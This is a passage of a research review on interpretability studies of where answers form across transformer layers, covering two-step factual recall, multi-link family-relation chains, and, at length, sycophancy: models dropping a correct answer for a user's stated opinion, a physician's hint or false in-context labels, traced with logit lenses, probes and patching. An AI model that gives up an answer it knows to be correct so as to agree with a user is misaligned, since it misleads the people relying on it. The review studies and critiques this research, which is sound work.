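Two dependent steps would produce this order, although the averages cover only the cases in which Patchscopes found the entity (46–75% for the bridge and 71–86% for the answer). Biran and colleagues also studied questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later on these questions than on those answered correctly. The second step may then have started too late, in layers that no longer held the necessary fact. To test this, they copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model more layers in which to finish. For up to 66% of the failures, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer, but some of these successes may be luck because the figure uses the best choice for each question.

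*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) found a similar deadline by inserting the correct bridge entity into the question at different layers. Inserting it at layers 2–10 of Qwen2.5-7B and 6–12 of Qwen3-8B raised accuracy on the second step from 3–6% to 20–26%, but inserting it at late layers didn't work. When the question named the entity outright, accuracy was 22–34%.

So some models do take the two steps in order, but two-step answers don't necessarily settle later than single facts. In Llama 3 8B, two-step answers appeared at layer 13.5 on average, while in Rana's experiments single facts became readable at layer 15 of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. The readouts differ, so a small delay is still possible, but a long one seems unlikely. The first step happens early and at an earlier token, so the second can happen at the last position at about the usual depth.

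### Longer chains with one-word answers

Multiple-choice tests offer little support for the idea that harder problems settle later. Gupta and colleagues found two phases on MMLU, collecting the options and then choosing one, but both occur within a single question, so they don't compare easy questions with hard ones. Qwen3-4B's hard decision layer was the same for easy and hard datasets.

In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) varied the number of steps and kept the form of the answer the same. They generated family stories with 2 to 10 links. In a two-link story, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the text ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The answer is always a single token from a list of 14 family relations. They applied the logit lens at the last token of 100 stories of each length, in models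 with up to 14 billion parameters.

In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for stories of all lengths. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it began to rise several layers earlier for shorter stories than for longer ones. Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues missed such differences because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens.

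The delay may be smaller than it looks, because the models were also less accurate on long stories. Suppose accuracy rises steadily from zero at layer 20 to its final value at layer 28, which is 80% for short stories and 20% for long ones. It passes 10% at layer 21 for short stories and layer 24 for long ones, even though it rises over the same layers for both. Comparing the settling depths of answers with equal final confidence would avoid this problem.

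Training can produce a clearer delay. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories. When they updated all the weights, accuracy on longer stories rose at later layers, especially in the larger models. When they trained only small additions to the attention weights, the models learned the task just as well but solved stories of all lengths at similar depths. The fully retrained models also lost their general ability to model language and did worse on stories longer than those in training.

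The researchers also changed one relation in a story and used activation patching to trace its effect. In most of the models without fine-tuning, information about the relation began to spread to later tokens at earlier layers when the story was longer. In stories about siblings only, the information also tended to reach the last position at earlier layers, but this did not happen in more varied stories. So these models seem to get more layers to work through a longer chain partly by starting earlier, which settling depth would not show.

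## Honest answers and sycophantic ones

A model that replaces a true answer with the user's would also have to find the true answer before discarding it. If so, the true answer should lead in the middle layers and the user's answer should overtake it later, so a sycophantic answer should settle later than an honest answer to the same question. The evidence is mixed. When a prompt contains false examples, middle layers can predict the true label better than the last layer does. But when a user states a wrong opinion, the true answer never leads in average readouts. The layers where the user's answer takes the lead are also close to those where any answer becomes readable.

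### False examples in the prompt

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave 11 language models up to 40 labeled examples before each text they had to classify. The labels were either all correct or consistently swapped, so that every positive review, for instance, was labeled "negative". Across 14 datasets, GPT-J, a 28-layer model, averaged 65.5% accuracy after examples with correct labels and 37.4% after examples with swapped ones.

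Under the logit lens, accuracy was similar with correct and false examples until layers 13 to 14, then improved with the correct ones and fell with the false ones. When the researchers removed everything after layer 16, accuracy with false examples rose by a net ten percentage points to 47.7%. This means that in at least one case in ten, the true label led at layer 16 and later layers overrode it.

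Late attention caused most of the decline. Removing only the attention heads after layer 16 gave 47.6%, while removing only the MLPs gave 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues then looked for what they called false induction heads, which attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class and promote those labels. Removing the top five, which they had found on a toy task, narrowed the gap between correct and false examples by 38.9% on average, while removing five random heads hardly narrowed it.

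The effect was much weaker in some models. Removing the late layers raised GPT2-XL's accuracy by 2.7 points and GPT-NeoX-20B's by only 0.9, and each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Halawi and colleagues also report that stopping at the layer where the two versions diverge improved accuracy on most datasets even when the examples were correct, so late layers can make answers worse without false information in the prompt.

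False examples also differ from a user's opinion because forty consistently swapped labels look like the definition of a new task, which a model can reasonably follow. When the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with A and B in one dataset, the middle layers no longer did better than chance. So the middle layers seem to rely on the ordinary meaning of the labels, and later layers seem to apply the meaning given in the examples.

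### A user's wrong opinion

*When Truth Is Overridden* tests how a user's stated opinion affects a model's answer. The researchers put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before MMLU questions, always naming a wrong option chosen at random. Seven models with roughly 7 billion parameters gave the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Some of these answers are not sycophantic, because a model sometimes picks the same wrong option on its own. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and spreads its errors evenly would pick the user's option 13% of the time without seeing the opinion.

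In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens favored neither the correct option nor the user's. The curves for the prompts with and without the user's opinion separated at layers 16 to 19. The correct option pulled ahead when the opinion was absent, but when it was present the user's option did, and the correct option never gained a strong lead. The researchers point this out but still describe the result as an override of learned knowledge. However, the average for the prompts with the opinion shows no established preference for the correct answer that later layers could override.

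The average would still favor the user's option even if the correct option led at layer 17 on a fifth of the questions. Measuring how often the correct option leads first and is then overtaken would require tracking each question separately across the layers.

### What the rescaled scores hide

The curves don't show logits or probabilities. At each layer, the researchers rescale the logits of the four options so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

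$$\text{DS}(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\min}}{l_{\max} - l_{\min}},$$

where $l_x$ is the logit of option $x$. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.) Logits of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 give scores of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Logits of 2, 5, 8 and 11 give exactly the same scores. If only the four options count, the top one has a probability of 25% in the first case and 95% in the second.

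The rescaling therefore magnifies tiny differences at layers where the options' logits are nearly equal. Random differences mostly cancel over many questions, but consistent ones remain. For example, the opinion prompt contains the user's letter one extra time. If this raised the letter's logit 0.01 above those of three tied options, the user's option would score 1 and the others 0. The curves for the two prompts are similar through layer 10, so the extra letter probably had little effect there, but it could shift the layer at which the curves appear to separate.

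The correct option's score can also fall when its logit hasn't changed. If the correct option has a logit of 5, the user's option 4, and the other two 3 and 2, the correct option scores 1. If the user's opinion then raises the logit of the user's option to 14 and changes no other logit, the correct option's score falls to 0.25, though it still leads the other two. The model may therefore have found the right answer even when the correct option's score is low. Plotting the correct option's margin over the user's option, and separately over the other two, would show whether the correct answer lost support or the user's answer gained it.

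### Patching at the last layer

The researchers also found that the two prompts' full output distributions under the logit lens stayed similar until the late layers and then diverged sharply. They interpret this as a second stage, in which a deeper change in the model's representations follows the change in preference. A simpler explanation is that the model becomes more confident in the late layers. If the option letters together have a probability of 1% at layer 19, even completely reversing their ranking hardly changes the distribution, but the same reversal has a large effect once one letter has a probability of 90%.

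For activation patching, the researchers chose the layer with the largest divergence, which was layer 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 27 in Qwen2.5-7B. Copying the plain run's state into the opinion run lowered Llama's agreement with the user by 36%. Copying the opinion run's state into the plain run raised it to 47%. Llama has 32 layers and Qwen has 28, so these patches were at or next to the end of the network, where a successful patch is weak evidence. To test whether the turning point matters, the researchers would have to patch around layers 16 to 19.

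### A physician's hint

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) describes a more informative intervention, on medical questions. The researchers added a hint after the answer options, such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." The hint always named a wrong option, and they attributed it to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a physician.

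The physician's hint lowered accuracy to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B, and hints from less senior people lowered it less. The paper reports a baseline of roughly 60%, but it also reports that these figures cover only questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, which would make the baseline 100%. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, though the order of the four sources by effect is clear.

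The researchers located the change with the logit lens. Their rule takes the first layer from which the hinted letter's probability stays at least 0.05 above the correct letter's. In relative depth, the three models differ widely:

| Model | Layers | Crossover layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 17 | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 28 | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 29 | 81% |

To test whether the state at this layer carries the hinted answer, Joswin and colleagues computed a difference for each question $q$ and added it to the run without a hint:

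$$h_q^{\text{baseline}} + \left(h_q^{\text{physician}} - h_q^{\text{baseline}}\right) = h_q^{\text{physician}}.$$

The sum is the state from the physician run, so this is activation patching. It switched the answer to the hinted letter on 63–82% of the questions where the hint itself had done so. The last position therefore already holds most of what the model needs to give the hinted answer by the crossover layer.

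Adding the average difference over all questions switched at most 7% of answers, no more than adding a random vector did. The researchers conclude that the effect of authority depends on each question's content and that there is no general "trust more" direction. But the hinted letter varies from question to question, so averaging cancels much of the part of the difference that favors any one letter. A fairer test would average separately for each pair of correct and hinted letters, much like Rana's moves between the centroids of two answers.

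### Whether the correct answer disappears

Joswin and colleagues also trained probes on runs without a hint to identify the correct letter, then applied them to runs with one. On questions where the physician's hint changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after the crossover layer. If the probes were still identifying the correct letter in the hinted runs shortly before the crossover, this is better evidence for an override than the average curves in *When Truth Is Overridden*.

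The order of the prompt may explain why the two studies differ. The user's opinion came before the question, while the physician's hint came after the options. When the hint comes last, the model can process the question and perhaps choose an option before reaching it. Wong and colleagues found signs of such an early choice, but only weak causal evidence for it.

The fall in probe accuracy doesn't show that the correct answer was erased, though the researchers describe it that way. A probe trained on runs without a hint may learn to predict the letter the model is about to output, which in those runs is usually the correct one. On a hinted run, such a probe would predict the hinted letter and score well below the chance level of 25%, even if the correct answer remained elsewhere in the state. The nonlinear probe has the same weakness because it was also trained without hinted runs. New probes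 trained on hinted runs could show whether the correct answer is still there. Paulo and colleagues did find correct answers in the states of models they had trained to answer falsely.

### The same question with a tuned lens

The logit lens can miss an answer in the middle layers, so a true answer could have formed earlier without appearing in either study. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, trained a tuned lens for each of three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. At every layer they measured the difference

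$$\Delta L = \text{logit}(t_u) - \text{logit}(t_s),$$

where $t_u$ is the option the model chooses without a stated view and $t_s$ the option it chooses with one. In Qwen, the difference was close to zero in early and middle layers even in the run without a stated view, and then rose steeply. With a stated view, it moved towards the sycophantic option by the last layer. The other two models followed broadly the same pattern.

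Each run ends by favoring the option the model chooses in it, so the final direction follows from the definitions, but the timing is informative. The tuned lens also shows no sign that the model favors the honest answer in early layers and then switches in later ones. This is again an average, so the model could still override the honest answer on some questions.

### Two findings on authority

Authority had a large effect in the medical study but almost none in *When Truth Is Overridden*, where describing the user as a beginner or an expert changed agreement by at most 4.4%. Joswin and colleagues point out that their medical titles matched the subject of the questions, while the earlier paper's descriptions of expertise were vague and often concerned a different field, as when a novice in statistics gives an opinion on quantum computing.

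They also suggest that a claim about a third person is more persuasive than a user's claim about themselves, but in the earlier study "I believe" produced 13.6% more agreement on average than "they believe". The mismatch of subjects seems a more plausible explanation, but the medical study changed several things at once, so it can't show which one mattered.

Feng and colleagues compared a user's suggestion with a Stanford professor's. The table shows how often each source led a model to abandon a correct answer for the suggested one:

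| Model | Direct answer: user, professor | After written reasoning: user, professor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51%, 51% | 25%, 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38%, 84% | 8%, 21% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22%, 50% | 14%, 23% |

When the models answered directly, the professor had far more influence than the user on Qwen and Gemma but not on Llama. Yet Llama had the lowest accuracy of the three after the physician's hint, so its response to authority seems to depend on the wording or the subject. The comparison between the professor and the user also mixes authority with politeness, because only the user adds "but I'm curious what you think", which invites the model to disagree.

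### Different kinds of sycophancy in one model

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divide sycophancy into three modes: agreeing out of warmth, flattering to win approval, and giving way to avoid conflict. They wrote a system prompt for each mode and a neutral one, and ran Gemma-2-9B on 948 situations with each of the four prompts. They then looked for the layers where the modes differ.

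The modes were most clearly separated at layer 18, but removing the directions that distinguish them had little effect there. Removal had its largest effect at layer 22 for the warm mode and at layer 26 for the conflict-avoiding one. Under the logit lens, the predicted tokens were nearly the same for all modes until about layer 23, and the output settled around layers 32 to 33 of 42. The researchers interpret this as three stages in which the model first represents the mode, then uses it, and finally expresses it in words.

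The evidence for the middle stage is a small effect. At layer 22, removing the directions for a mode did only 1–6% as much damage as zeroing the entire layer, after subtracting the effect of random directions. The researchers examined internal states at only six layers, four apart, so the exact peaks are uncertain. Early separation is unsurprising when the system prompt describes the mode, but a probe still separated the modes with 96.7% accuracy when only the situation suggested them.

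The study shows why the layer where sycophancy appears depends on the measurement. A researcher using the same prompts could place sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B at layer 18, 22, 26 or 33. The study compares ways of agreeing, so it doesn't show whether an honest answer comes first.

### Overrides in written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing, it can also change its answer from one sentence to the next. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) studies this in four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. It uses science questions that each model usually answered correctly, placed at the end of conversations in which the user had shared a personal worry and then suggested a wrong answer.

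For each sentence $k$ of the reasoning, he let the model complete the text 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. With $a_k$ as the share of correct final answers when the model continues after sentence $k$, the importance of the sentence is

$$\text{Imp}(k) = a_{k-1} - a_k.$$

A sentence is a sycophantic anchor if it lowers the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points, for example from 80% to 25%. In one conversation, the user said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village and suggested a wrong answer about tidal waves. The model at first favored the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In its fifth sentence, it mentioned the village and leaned towards the user's answer. The logarithm of the odds for the correct answer over the user's fell from +5.4 to −2.4. If the logarithms are natural, the odds went from about 220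 to 1 in favor of the correct answer to about 11 to 1 against it.

Here a true answer clearly comes first and is then replaced, but the change happens between sentences. It doesn't show the order of events across the layers that compute a single token. Duszenko trained probes only on the last quarter of the layers and reports the best probe for each model, so his results show where sycophancy appears in the text. The anchors tended to come early, around 5–15% of the way through the reasoning.

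The probes predicted whether an answer would be sycophantic with 55–68% accuracy at the end of the prompt and 73–78% at the anchor (chance is 50%). Duszenko concludes that the prompt doesn't determine sycophancy in advance. That conclusion fits the Llama-based model, whose probe started at 55%, better than the smallest Qwen-based model, whose probe rose only from 68% to 77%. In that Qwen-based model, about two thirds of the probe's improvement over chance was already present before the reasoning began.

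The shift away from the correct answer need not be final, either. In the Llama-based model, Duszenko counted 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 509 responses, or nearly three per response. The share of correct answers can fall by 50 percentage points at most twice without recovering, so in some responses the model must have moved back towards the correct answer between anchors.

Feng and colleagues found similar shifts when they applied the tuned lens at ten points in the reasoning. In responses where reasoning introduced sycophancy, the model first favored its unbiased answer and gradually moved to the user's. In others it moved the other way. They had grouped the responses by final answer, which fixes where each average ends, but the different starting points still show that the model sometimes ends with a different answer from the one it first favored.

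Reasoning reduced agreement with the user in all three models in the table, but a model that stops agreeing hasn't necessarily returned to its own answer. With written reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B moved to a third option in 31–37% of cases, up from 4–5% without it.

### Where any answer becomes readable

The layers in these studies are close to those where the same models' ordinary answers appear. In Llama-3.1-8B, the physician's answer takes over at layer 17 and the user's at layer 19. Its hard decision layer is 18 on three of four datasets, and the onset of factual answers is at layer 15. In Gemma-2-9B, the onset of factual answers is at layer 26, and the physician's answer takes over at layer 28.

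Before these layers, a readout at the last position shows little preference among the options, whatever the prompt contains. Even if the user's opinion affected only which option the model chooses, and not when or how it chooses, the plain run and the opinion run would look alike until about layer 17 and then diverge, one showing the correct letter and the other the user's. They were certain to diverge because Joswin and colleagues plotted questions that the model answered correctly without the opinion and wrongly with it. The user's letter therefore had to overtake the correct one at some layer, and it could hardly do so before either letter was readable.

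The same limitation weakens the evidence against an override. The model might settle on the correct option while it processes the list, then replace it before any letter appears at the last position. Testing this would require patching or probing at the option tokens as well.

A preference for one option letter can also look like an override. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) report in *Playing Devil's Advocate* that Gemma 2 27B had a 93% bias towards option A on questions about philosophical opinions, so they asked every question with the options in both orders. A model that always answers A would seem 100% sycophantic if the user's view were always option A, but 50% sycophantic if both orders were used. Such a default could also make A the leading answer in the middle layers, before the user's choice of B overtakes it in later layers. When A is also the correct answer, this would look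 the same as the model giving up a correct answer to agree with the user.

### Late losses without a user's opinion

A correct answer can become weaker in late layers even without social pressure. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how many times a letter occurs in a word. When the true count was 1, 2 or 3, the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. But in most layers, probes on the word's last token identified the correct count more than 80% of the time.

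Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama's answers were spread almost evenly. When a model answered wrongly, the gap between the probability of its answer and that of the correct one grew in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers attribute about 4 percentage points of this growth to the second-to-last MLP, 9 to the last attention layer and 8 to the last MLP. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP added about 7.5 points and the last attention layer almost nothing.

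Part of the widening gap may come from rising confidence rather than suppression. Suppose the probability of the wrong count rises from 3% in a middle layer to 60% at the end, while that of the correct count rises from 2% to 30%. The gap grows from 1 to 30 percentage points, even though the correct count becomes 15 times as probable. The patching results are more direct evidence of suppression, at least in Qwen, where copying the state of one last-layer attention head from a run that favored the correct answer made the answer worse. Either way, a correct answer that falls behind late in the network does not by itself indicate sycophancy, because in these models a habit of answering "1" can produce the same pattern.

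Measurements from different stages of training also cast doubt on the idea that preference training adds an override to a model that would otherwise answer honestly. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in three model families. On questions about opinions, the base models already agreed with the user 71–72% of the time, and instruction tuning raised this to 80–92%. Across nine comparisons on three benchmarks, preference training increased sycophancy in only four, by 4.2 percentage points on average. A base model may agree with a stated opinion because, in its training text, people who state an answer are often right, or the next speaker often agrees with them.

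### Controls that would isolate sycophancy

Comparing a prompt with an opinion to one without it changes several things at once. The opinion adds a letter, a claim about the answer and a person who holds the claim. Researchers could separate these by asking the same question in several versions that all point to the same wrong option, B:

- **Letter only:** "My copy of this quiz has a stain next to option B."
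- **Claim without a user's opinion:** "The answer key says B."
- **User's opinion:** "I believe the right answer is B."

If B becomes the leading answer at the same layer whether the answer key or the user names it, that layer shows when the model adopts an answer supplied in the prompt, whatever the source. For the layer to be specific to sycophancy, it would have to differ between these two versions on questions where both change the model's answer and leave it equally confident. This comparison also needs the usual controls for option position and prompt wording.

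The honest and sycophantic answers being compared should also match in how confident the model was before it saw the opinion. When answering directly, all six models that Feng and colleagues tested gave way more often if their original answer was wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, adopted the user's suggestion 73% of the time when it had been wrong and 51% when it had been right. A model probably gives way on questions it was less certain about, and its answers to these might settle late even without an opinion. Comparing each sycophantic answer with the answer to the same question in the plain run would partly control for this.

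To test for an override, researchers could count the questions on which the correct letter leads by a clear margin for several layers of the opinion run and then falls behind. They would need the same count for answers that the answer key changed. If the correct letter leads early in 20% of the answers changed by the user and 19% of those changed by the key, the early lead has little to do with sycophancy.

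Patching could then show whether the early lead affects the answer. Researchers would copy the last-position state from the plain run into the opinion run at each layer. They would compare the effect with that of copying a state from a different question with the same correct letter, and with that of random changes of equal size. When Kelkar and colleagues added random vectors to the middle layer of Qwen 3 32B, the model's preference for the user's view fell by 0.76 logits on average. Vectors for critical roles such as a skeptic or a judge reduced it only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations more than that, so part of what looks like a return to honesty can come from disturbing the model in any direction.
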